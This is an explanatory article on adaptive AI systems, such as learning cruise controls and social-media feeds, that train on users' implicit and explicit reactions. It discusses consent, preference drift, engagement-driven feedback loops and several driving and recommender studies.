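# Adaptive AI that learns from the reactions of the people it serves: consent, preference drift and feedback loops

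## How people train the systems that serve them

Adaptive AI systems change their behavior in response to data about their users. Some of this data is feedback people give on purpose, such as star ratings, but far more comes from ordinary use, as when a driver presses the accelerator, a viewer stops scrolling, or someone rephrases a question to a chatbot. Engineers use these reactions as a *training signal*, meaning any data used to change how a system behaves. Users therefore help train the system, often without knowing it. They also get used to the system, so their reactions may partly reflect what it did earlier.

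### One commuter, four steps

A commuter might drive the same stretch of motorway every morning using adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers express this gap as a *time headway*, the number of seconds between the vehicle ahead passing a point on the road and the commuter's car reaching it. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second, so a two-second headway means following about 60 metres behind.

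One morning she comes up behind a lorry and pulls out to pass it. The car gathers speed too gently for her, and she presses the accelerator. A week later, behind another lorry, the car pulls away harder and she leaves the pedal alone. Four steps lie between those two mornings:

1. The system acts. The cruise control accelerates at a rate its makers chose for an average driver.
2. The person reacts. Her press of the pedal is an *override*, a driver's voluntary correction of an active driving aid, by pedal or by changing the set speed.
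3. Software records the reaction and interprets it. The car stores the pedal position, the speed and the distance to the lorry, and a program converts them into a claim about her: she wants stronger acceleration here.
4. An update changes the system, which then acts differently, and the cycle starts again.

Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* that pressing the accelerator suspends adaptive cruise control only until the driver releases the pedal, while pressing the brake switches it off. They propose treating the acceleration a driver produces by overriding the system as the acceleration it should have produced unprompted. Their test driver was a motorway commuter.

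That proposal depends on the third step, which involves most of the guesswork. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) assume that drivers who step in reveal a mismatch between the car's behaviour and their personal wishes. This assumption is reasonable but has limits. The commuter may have pressed the pedal because a van was close behind her, or because she was late that day, and the pedal position is the same in each case.

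The fourth step can happen both during use and afterwards. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which the driver's feedback changes the preferred gap during the drive, and remote servers later retrain the underlying model on what the driver did after taking over.

In 2019, Hyundai announced a cruise control that learns the driver's habits. Kia's owner's manual page *Based on driving style* describes one that continuously adapts its following distance, acceleration and reaction speed. It learns only while the driver is driving without cruise control, and the driver can also adjust the style by hand. The commuter's car, which learns from corrections made while the cruise control is on, is closer to the research designs.

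### The same loop in feeds and assistants

A *recommender system* picks or ranks what a person sees on an online platform. The definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, also covers the ordering of search results. These systems typically build a model of each user from clicks, purchases and ratings, then look for similar users or similar items.

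*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) defines an *AI assistant* by its function, as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and whose job is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. An assistant that sends the wrong email still qualifies, but it is malfunctioning. The standard in this definition is the user's expectations, which months of use can shift.

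| Step | Cruise control | Video feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts | Accelerates past a lorry | Plays a clip | Answers a question |
| The person reacts | Presses the accelerator | Swipes the clip away | Asks again in other words |
| Software interprets | Too slow for this driver | Not interested | The answer missed the point |
| An update follows | Stronger acceleration next time | Fewer clips of that kind | Future answers of a different kind |

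Many updates use a *reward*, a number that scores what the system did. Training adjusts the system to make this number as large as possible. A feed's designers might use minutes watched, while the designers of the commuter's car might deduct a point for every override. Only what enters the score affects the training. This is a weakness because the car's score improves as much if the commuter gives up correcting it as it does if the car comes to suit her better.

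*A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing at Honda's research institute, borrows a fuller cycle from earlier work on personalization. In this cycle, designers try to understand the driver, deliver the adapted function, then measure its impact and adjust. The basic four-step loop doesn't measure impact, so it can run for years on override counts without anyone finding out whether the commuter is better off.

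### Implicit and explicit feedback

The commuter could also have opened a menu and chosen a shorter gap. That would be *explicit feedback*, a deliberate judgement given to the system, such as a rating, a survey answer or a changed setting. Her pedal press is *implicit feedback*, behaviour recorded as evidence of what a person wants, even though they did not mean it as an answer. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) notes that people who give implicit feedback are doing their own task and may not know that anyone is using their behaviour as feedback.

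Hasenjäger and colleagues compare explicit and implicit personalization in cars. Explicit personalization gives drivers a feeling of control, but using a menu takes attention, which can be dangerous at speed, and drivers are limited to settings they can readily understand. Most of the adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems the survey describes offer only a handful of fixed time gaps. Implicit personalization requires no extra thought and allows much finer adjustment, such as a different acceleration behind a lorry than behind a car. However, drivers may not know what the system has inferred or why the car's behaviour has changed, and the result may not match what they expected.

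Implicit feedback is also more plentiful, because everyone produces clicks and viewing times but few people rate things. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* that those who do rate things tend to be more expressive, so a system that relied on ratings alone would cater to them. Clicks and viewing times are easy to misread, however. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the standard examples of an accidental click, a present bought for someone else, and a film the user ignored because it never appeared on the screen.

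Whether implicit feedback tends to be positive or negative also depends on the product. Recommender research usually treats it as positive, since a click or a purchase suggests interest. An override is nearly the opposite, because the driver is objecting to what the machine is doing. Xu and colleagues call overrides implicit feedback and, in the same paper, explicit labels of what the driver expected. The wording is loose, but it fits the commuter's case. She pressed a driving control to move the car, but her press was closer to a complaint than most clicks are.

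Some people go further and act deliberately to teach the system. Li and colleagues call this *intentional implicit feedback*. Their example is a student who quickly skips videos she normally enjoys, hoping that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, will offer her something else. Hasenjäger and colleagues make the same distinction between drivers who drive normally, unaware that the car is building a model, and drivers who use the pedals to influence what the system does later. The sensor readings can be identical in both cases. If a feed records the student's skips as dislike, it gives her what she wanted for the moment, but its record of her tastes is wrong.

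### Three uses of one reaction

Once the car has stored the commuter's override, the company can do several things with it, and her share of the benefit depends on which it chooses.

It can adjust her *personal profile*, which is what a system has learned about one user and applies only to that user. She benefits directly. If the software correctly interpreted what she did on Monday to correct the car, it overtakes better for her the following week.

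It can add the override to the training data for the *shared model*, the part of a system that is trained on many users' data and serves all of them. Her press is then one of perhaps millions. If the next version drives better, she gains a little, along with everyone else, as long as she still owns the car and receives the update. But if most drivers prefer gentler overtaking than she does, the pooled data will move the default away from what she prefers. Still, she has relied on other people's data since she bought the car, before it had any of hers, so the dilution of her influence is part of an exchange.

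A company can also use its record of people's behaviour for purposes unrelated to the service it provides. A platform can sell advertising based on what a viewer paused to look at. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the carmaker General Motors of collecting drivers' locations and behaviour, including every instance of hard braking, and selling the data to consumer reporting agencies without drivers' consent. Insurers then used the agencies' reports to set rates and refuse cover. "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company," one customer told a service representative. The FTC finalised a settlement in January 2026 that bars the company from disclosing such data to those agencies for five years.

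In that case the driver was left worse off. Data on hard braking can be used in very different ways. A cruise control that learns may take a sharp press of the brake as a sign that the gap was too short and treat the driver more gently, while an insurer takes it as a reason to charge her more. She can't tell from the pedal which of these uses she is contributing to, and one stored record can serve them all at once.

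### What has changed when the setting changes

Suppose the commuter's cruise control started with a headway of two seconds and, three months later, keeps one of 1.6 seconds, and she now hardly touches the pedals. Several different sequences of events could explain this.

She may have wanted 1.6 seconds all along. In that case, the factory setting was wrong for her, and the car's estimate now matches her preference.

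Or she was happy with the two-second gap at first and pressed the accelerator because a new job made her late. The software treated the presses as a sign that she wanted to follow more closely, and shortened the gap. After weeks of driving with the shorter gap, she has come to prefer it, and two seconds now feels sluggish.

Or she would still choose two seconds if asked, but 1.6 seconds no longer bothers her enough to do anything about it. In that case, her *tolerance*, the range of system behaviour she accepts without objecting or intervening, has widened.

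*Preference drift* covers the last two histories. It is a change over time in what a person wants or tolerates, whatever the cause. For example, the commuter's preferences could change because she now has a baby in the back seat. The part of the drift that the system itself causes is the *induced shift*. The four steps become a *feedback loop* when the system causes such a shift in the commuter and her changed reactions are then used to retrain it. If the car has only learned what she always wanted, her preferences have not drifted. Ordinary variation is also different from drift. Hasenjäger and colleagues point out that drivers' preferences depend on their state and on the situation. Someone who follows closely on Mondays and hangs back on Sundays may not be drifting.

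Asking her which gap she would choose only partly separates the histories. She answers "two seconds" if her tolerance has widened, and "1.6" in both of the other cases. Telling a corrected estimate from a changed preference requires evidence of what she wanted before the car began to adapt. Working out how much of the change the car induced also requires some idea of how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, base their approach to feeds on that comparison. They warn that a system could overwrite a user's preferences entirely and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed *engaged* (kept clicking, watching or coming back).

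### Served and used by the same act

People often use one another without doing wrong. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, takes an example from Kant in which a client uses a mason to get a house and the mason uses the client to get money. Both know the arrangement, and either can refuse it. The commuter's position is less comfortable because pressing the pedal to pass a lorry also produces a training example, and she can't do one without the other unless the car lets her switch the learning off.

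The company may be using only data about the driver, rather than the driver herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes one account on which an agent uses a person by intentionally doing something to or with them in pursuit of an end, while intending their presence or participation to contribute to that end. On this account, an agent can use someone while also trying to benefit them, as when a doctor enrols a patient in a drug study partly in the hope of curing him. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, reject the account because it implies that a doctor who simply saves a patient's life is using him. The encyclopedia also leaves open whether using information derived from a person, such as their social media activity, counts as using the person. If the account is right, the learning car looks like a clearer case of using people than a purchased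 database does, because its designers built it to improve from drivers' corrections and so intend drivers to participate.

Whether the use is wrong is a further matter. On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, someone uses another *merely* as a means when they do not, as a matter of principle, make the use conditional on that person's genuine, actual consent. It is not enough that the person happens to agree. Kleingeld imagines a dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments, and one prisoner who sincerely approves. His approval does nothing to redeem the dictator, who would have gone ahead regardless. The commuter's case is incomparably milder, but the reasoning carries over: a company that would log her overrides whatever she said cannot defend itself by pointing out that she likes the car. (The law is another question, since European data protection rules accept grounds other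 than consent.)

The view that using people without their consent is wrong has a well-known difficulty, which helps the company's case. Someone who stands in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of their eyes uses the stranger without asking, and hardly anyone would call that wrong. Perhaps logging a driver's pedal presses is no worse, since it neither burdens her nor takes anything from her. The comparison is strongest when the data is used only to make her own overtaking smoother. It fails once an insurer charges her more because of the data. It is also strained if the system's learning changes how close to a lorry she is willing to drive, because providing shade doesn't change the stranger.

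## What clicks, pauses and silence reveal about a preference

A video feed infers what people want from dozens of small behaviours, most of which are harder to interpret than the commuter's pedal press.

### Preference and confidence

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) described a classic method that began with a television recommender, which had records of what its viewers had watched but no ratings.

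A viewing record doesn't measure how much someone liked something, as a star rating does. Someone who watches a series every week may like it less than a film they saw once and loved. But repeated viewing suggests that the choice was no accident, so Hu and colleagues split each record into two numbers, a preference and a degree of confidence in that preference.

Let r be the amount of a show a viewer has watched, measured in full viewings, so that watching 70% of it once gives r = 0.7. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is c = 1 + αr, where α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing. "Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" reports good experimental results with α = 40.

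| Viewing record | r | Preference p | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched 70% of it | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched it twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

The model gives every viewer a list of numbers, x, and every show a list of the same length, y. It predicts a viewer's preference for a show by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, written x·y. Training searches for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

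Σ c (p − x·y)² + λ (Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The sum on the left covers every pairing of a viewer with a show. An error about a show someone watched twice counts 81 times as much as an equal error about a show they never watched. The part after λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Viewers with similar histories get similar lists, so the system tends to recommend to each of them what the others watched.

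If there is no record of a viewer watching a show, she may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and r is zero either way. Hu and colleagues keep these cases in the calculation at low confidence, because without them the data would contain only apparent approval. A recorded viewing is ambiguous too, because the viewer may have left the television on after the previous programme or fallen asleep. Repetition filters out one-off accidents of this kind but not habits, so someone who dozes off in front of the same late show every night will seem to like it a lot.

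Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that models of this family also treat tastes as fixed. If recommendations change what a viewer likes, the model counts her new behaviour as further evidence of tastes she had all along.

### Many predictions, one score

Large platforms now predict many reactions separately and combine the predictions. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The description that X (2026) published with a May update lists 15 predicted actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering on a post and following its author. Four others are signs of displeasure (tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting). The system estimates the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight,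 which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34 and ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to like it. Users' behaviour doesn't determine how much weight a reply should have. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, who had no agreed method for finding the weights that best keep users coming back.

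Instagram also infers enjoyment from users' actions and the time they spend on posts. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model first narrows the available posts to about 700, and the system then scores about 500 of them. One of its predictions is how likely the user is to "enjoy" a post, based on whether they liked, commented on or reshared it, how long they spent on it, and how long people are expected to spend on that type of media. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a ranking formula for Facebook's short videos that considers watch time, comments and likes, and explains that people's interactions with videos their friends have reacted to are used in further training.

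### Position and exposure

People can only react to what they notice, and they notice the top of a list more than the rest. This distortion is called *position bias*. Suppose a feed displays one clip 1,000 times in slot 1 and another 1,000 times in slot 5:

| | Clip in slot 1 | Clip in slot 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 90 | 45 |
| Share of displays people look at | 90% | 30% |
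| Clicks per display | 9% | 4.5% |
| Clicks per look | 10% | 15% |

Suppose the clip in slot 1 gets twice as many clicks as another clip, but people look at it 900 times and at the other only 300 times. The other clip gets more clicks per look, so it ranks higher by that measure. A system that ranks by raw clicks leaves the weaker clip on top, where it keeps getting the clicks that seem to justify its place.

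The correction needs an estimate of how often people look at each slot. Engineers can get one by showing the same clip in different slots at random, since any difference in clicks then comes from the slot. The correction also assumes that position affects only whether people look. If they also click on the top item because they trust the ranking, 10% is still too high an estimate of its appeal. Instagram separately predicts how users will respond to the first post in a feed, including whether they will skip it or spend more than ten seconds on it.

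*Exposure bias* is harder to correct, because a clip the feed never showed has no clicks to adjust. In the television model, a show that a viewer ignored a hundred times and a show she never came across both have an r of zero, with the same confidence. Modern systems make this worse because their early stages use past behaviour to choose which items the later stages can rank. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, for example, describes fetching photos and videos based on the user's engagement history. If a viewer would love documentaries but has never come across one, such a system has little basis for fetching any. Her interest can show up in the data only if the feed shows her some on a guess, which risks boring her.

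Exposure bias also affects tests of whether a recommender works. If engineers check a new system against old viewing records, it scores well for predicting what people watched when the old system chose what to show them. Suggesting something better that nobody had the chance to watch doesn't raise its score.

### Silence and pauses

People often don't react to what they are shown. A clip plays to the end, and the viewer neither likes it nor swipes it away. She may be enjoying it, or she may have put the phone down to stir a pan. She may also have tapped "not interested" on a dozen similar clips last month, seen no difference and given up. The log is identical in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish approval from inattention or resignation.

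The data doesn't show why a user did nothing, so designers have to choose an interpretation, and their choices differ between products. In the television model, doing nothing about a show counts as weak evidence against it, while in a car that learns from overrides, doing nothing counts as satisfaction.

Cunningham and colleagues report that people often make little use of buttons for objecting, such as "not interested", but that their choices agree well with survey answers when they do. A tap is therefore good evidence of dislike. The buttons still help less than they might, because so few people use them that the absence of a tap reveals little about a preference.

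Platforms learn more from silence by timing how long people pause on a post. Long pauses are still ambiguous, because people linger over posts that appal them as well as posts that delight them. Instagram compares viewing time with the time expected for that type of media, which accounts for videos naturally taking longer than photos but can't show whether the viewer was delighted or disgusted.

Meta tested such inferences by asking people on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, so viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. The rules also missed more than half of the videos that viewers did consider a match. These figures describe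 one company's rules of thumb, and a platform could learn more from behaviour than those rules did. A model that Meta trained on the survey answers reached a precision of 63.2%. It took the main ranking system's existing predictions of people's behaviour as inputs, so the behaviour contained useful information that the rules did not capture.

### Choosing what one doesn't want

Even a perfect record of what people saw and chose wouldn't always show what they want, because people sometimes choose things they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

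Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and consuming it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the considered self remains interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulsive self, which makes the user go on to the next item without deciding to. They call p the content's *moreishness*.

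A session then has a wanted part, lasting 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, lasting p/(1 − p). Each item in the wanted part brings a net gain of v − W, and each item in the unwanted part loses W. Adding them up gives

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if expected satisfaction is negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, four feeds compare as follows:

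| Feed | q | p | Session length | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Making the original feed more moreish doubles the session length, as does making it hold the considered self's interest for longer, but the first change eliminates the user's satisfaction and the second doubles it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. As p rises, use climbs steadily until p passes 2/3, when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only moreishness, the level that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit.

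A company can cause these problems without being greedy. The platform in the model tries to make its users happy but mistakenly equates happiness with use. Moreish content is not always bad. If more gripping clips are also more enjoyable, use and satisfaction rise together up to a point and then diverge.

Under the model, a platform can look for the difference by counting how many people choose to visit, as well as how long they stay. It can also suggest a break during a session, and if many people then leave, impulse was probably keeping them there. The model doesn't establish how common impulse-driven sessions are on real platforms. It also treats the considered self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, which someone who enjoys an unproductive evening might dispute. People in the industry are familiar with the pattern, though. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's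 founder, writing in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter that tested whether a real feed shows people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

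The table shows the difference between the engagement and chronological rankings in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers in the chronological feed varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
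| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The ranking did slightly better than date order at finding tweets people wanted. It did worse for political tweets, and the ones it chose were much angrier. Users' choices about whom to follow can't alone explain the difference, because both sets of tweets came from the same users' accounts and the date-ordered set reflected those choices.

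The audit captured one moment, so it can't establish lasting effects on users. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and people scrolling normally don't stop to assess every tweet. The ranking had probably influenced whom participants followed, so the chronological feed doesn't fully reflect their free choice.

X has since changed its system, but a later study found a similar gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values users said they held. Users' stated values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those the ranking amplified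 (−0.15), though in a replication the second correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues' results also suggest that some reactions are better evidence of people's values than others. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to argue, yet Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose that users argue with posts they disagree with, and the system then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual reactions covers only 961 reactions from 149 people.

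### Stated preferences and long-term value

When people are asked what they want, their considered answers can be as partisan as their impulsive clicks. Milli and colleagues built each user a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of roughly 20 they had assessed. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A wider pool of tweets might have contained civil ones from the other side that users would have welcomed.

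Like ratings, survey answers are scarce and come from an unrepresentative group. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta had to reweight their responses to correct for this bias. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers. Surveys can add to behavioural data, but predictions this inaccurate could hardly replace it.

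The best evidence for ranking by engagement comes from *holdouts*, long experiments in which a platform withholds its usual ranking from some users. In 2020, people given a roughly chronological feed for three months spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter users in a similar group that the company set up in 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Several platforms told the workshop that such users also came back less, and that the effect lasted for months or years. However, the normal feeds in these experiments used more than predicted engagement, so it can't explain the whole difference. Writers in Lawfare who have worked in or studied large platforms argue that companies that want to last have reasons to look beyond engagement.

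In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits are better evidence of how much someone benefits than long sessions are, because the person's considered self decides whether to visit. The evidence is still weak, since someone whose feed is very hard to stop scrolling can be only just willing to open the app and get no overall benefit from it.

Short-term use can also be a poor guide to later use. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people came back. When YouTube later demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but overtook that of a comparison group within three months. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment by removing several quality measures, including those against clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month, these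 users viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a test that short would have favoured the worse feed.

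## How cars learn from drivers and passengers

Drivers correct a cruise control far less often than viewers react to a feed, but each correction contains more detail. When a driver presses the accelerator behind a lorry, the car can record both that she objected and how fast she chose to go. Passengers can't make these corrections, so researchers who want a car to learn from them have to ask for their opinions or infer their feelings.

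### Learning a following distance

Zhao and colleagues built a cruise control that learns a driver's preferred gap to the car ahead from how she drives without it and how she corrects it.

While the cruise control is off, the car records how the driver follows other vehicles. Remote computers then analyse the recordings using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward that would explain the driver's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, finding behaviour that earns a given reward.

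In this system, the reward depends on the car's speed, v, and its gap to the vehicle ahead, g:

r(v, g) = α₁φ₁(v, g) + α₂φ₂(v, g) + …

The researchers fix the functions φ in advance, and the algorithm finds weights α that make the driver's recorded choices look close to the best available. Her preferred gap at any speed v is then the g that gives the highest reward.

Suppose the commuter usually keeps about 50 metres behind the next vehicle at 108 km/h. When the gap grows to 70 metres she closes it, and when it shrinks to 35 she eases off. A reward that peaks near 50 metres explains this behaviour. Repeating the calculation at other speeds produces a table of preferred gaps, which the cruise control follows when she switches it on. But if she stays at 50 metres only because other drivers move into any longer gap, the algorithm will wrongly infer that she likes 50 metres.

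The second kind of evidence is how she uses the pedals while the cruise control is on. The software treats pressing the accelerator as a request for a shorter gap and pressing the brake as a request for a longer one. A single press may not show the gap she wants, because drivers may release the pedal before they reach it or get there in several presses. The software therefore ignores the briefest presses, estimates the gap she was aiming for, and adjusts the table for that speed and similar ones. It also keeps every gap within fixed safety limits, in case she made a mistake or was reacting to an emergency.

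Five people tested four versions in a simulator:

| Version | Time spent pressing a pedal | Presses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed headway chosen by the driver | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Gap learned from manual driving | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| Fixed headway, adjusted by corrections | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| Gap learned from manual driving, adjusted by corrections | 7.5% | 4.1 |

Most of the reduction in pedal time came from the corrections. Adding them to a fixed headway cut pedal time by about 12 percentage points. Learning from manual driving as well cut it by less than one more point, though it also reduced the number of presses. The fixed version was a weak baseline because it offered only headways of one, three or four seconds, so a driver who wanted two seconds had no setting that matched.

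An average over five people can hide large individual differences. In unfamiliar traffic, one driver used the pedals 11.2% of the time with the full system but only 6.7% with the fixed headway. Zhao and colleagues use pedal time as their measure of comfort and trust, but it would also fall if drivers gave up intervening.

### Learning a speed for each place

Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, studied a cruise control that also uses speed limits and maps. It slows down for bends, reaches a lower limit exactly at the sign, and speeds up for a higher limit only after passing the sign. Without driver intervention, it never exceeds the limit.

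Drivers often disagree with it, but only in certain places. Earlier work by the same group found that a driver might intervene at a few bends on a commute and leave similar bends alone. The researchers therefore designed a rule that learns a speed for each stretch of road instead of a general driving style. After a drive in which someone has used the pedals, the rule works as follows:

1. It stretches the override backwards along the road. People take time to react, so whatever the driver disliked began before the pedal press. The end of the override stays where it was, and the start moves back by half the override's length. The shift is smaller near sharp bends and never exceeds the distance the car covers in three seconds.
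2. It adjusts the speeds in the stretched section so that they join up smoothly with the speed just before it.
3. It averages the driver's speed with the speed the car had planned, because people tend to overreact when they correct a machine.
4. It smooths the result, which becomes the car's plan for the next drive.

If d is any point in the override and e is the point where it ends, the first step moves d to d − ½(e − d). An override that ran from the 1,000-metre mark to the 1,060-metre mark would now start at 970 metres. The third step sets the new speed at each point to

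v(new) = ½ [v(car) + v(driver)]

Because of the averaging, the speed the car learns depends partly on the speed the manufacturer started with. Suppose the car plans to take a bend at 60 km/h and the commuter always presses the accelerator until it reaches 70. Ignoring the smoothing, the car will plan 65 km/h for the next drive, then 67.5, then 68.75. The difference halves each time, so after n drives it is 10/2ⁿ km/h. But the commuter may well stop pressing at 67.5, because the last 2.5 km/h isn't worth the effort. If the car had started at 80 km/h and she had braked to 70 each time, she might have stopped correcting it at 72.5. The same driver would then have taught two cars different speeds, because each car stops learning once its speed is within her tolerance.

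Changes to the set speed work differently. If a driver uses the lever to add 5 km/h, the system copies the change in full.

### The Porsche test

The researchers recruited 43 people internally, all regular users of driver aids, and put them in a moving simulator on a winding 4.5 km country road, which took about three and a half minutes to drive. After two practice drives, each participant drove the route twice with the ordinary system, correcting it whenever they liked, and a third time without intervening. They then did the same with the learning version, which had already learned from their second drive and updated itself after each new drive.

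| Measure | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any override | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time pressing a pedal | 22.32% | 12.04% |

Of the 43 participants, 34 rated the learning system higher overall, six rated it lower and three rated the two systems the same. For the speeds alone, 40 preferred the learning system.

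The fall in override time looks larger than it should because the researchers counted overrides differently for the two systems. With the ordinary system, a changed set speed counted as an override for as long as it was in effect. The learning system remembered earlier changes, and the researchers counted only new ones. Remembering a setting does save the driver some work, but a driver who moved a lever once and then did nothing for a minute was hardly correcting the car for that minute. Pedal time is the fairer comparison, and it fell by a little under half.

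Everyone also tried the ordinary system first, because the learning system needed their corrections. Participants had driven the same short road five times before they reached the second system, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also knew that the systems adjusted to them in some way, which could have made them more generous. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of more than a full point in satisfaction with the speeds. Because the session lasted only an hour, the study can't show whether drivers would eventually stop correcting the car or keep finding new things to change.

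The learning system treated every override as deliberate, so it also learned from unintended ones, and the drivers affected found it irritating to undo what it had learned. The averaging probably made this worse, because one opposite press of the pedal removes only about half of a mistake. Schwager and colleagues propose that future versions first classify why a driver intervened, and then learn only from corrections the driver repeats in the same place. Such a system would not learn from the commuter's driving on one late morning, but it could still learn from a month of late mornings.

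Participants most often complained that the car gave no explanation for its behavior. When the display showed a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h, the car could still go faster or slower because of earlier overrides. A system that had always kept to the limit could therefore learn from its driver to exceed it. Participants suggested adding an icon or a short message. Several rated the ordinary system higher overall even though they preferred the learning system's speeds. The researchers conclude that carmakers should tell customers explicitly that the system learns from their interventions.

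### When the driver does nothing

Most of the time, a driver using cruise control doesn't touch the pedals, and designers disagree about what to make of this.

Xu and colleagues discard data from overtakes in which the cruise control did all the accelerating. They argue that only an active press of the accelerator reveals how much acceleration the driver wants, because acceleration the driver accepts may be ideal or merely good enough. Their one driver made three round trips on a French motorway. The driver was not allowed to override the cruise control on the first trip, drove manually on the second, and was free to press the accelerator with the cruise control on during the third. Of the 223 overtakes, the researchers kept the 88 manual ones and the 52 with an override, and dropped the other 83.

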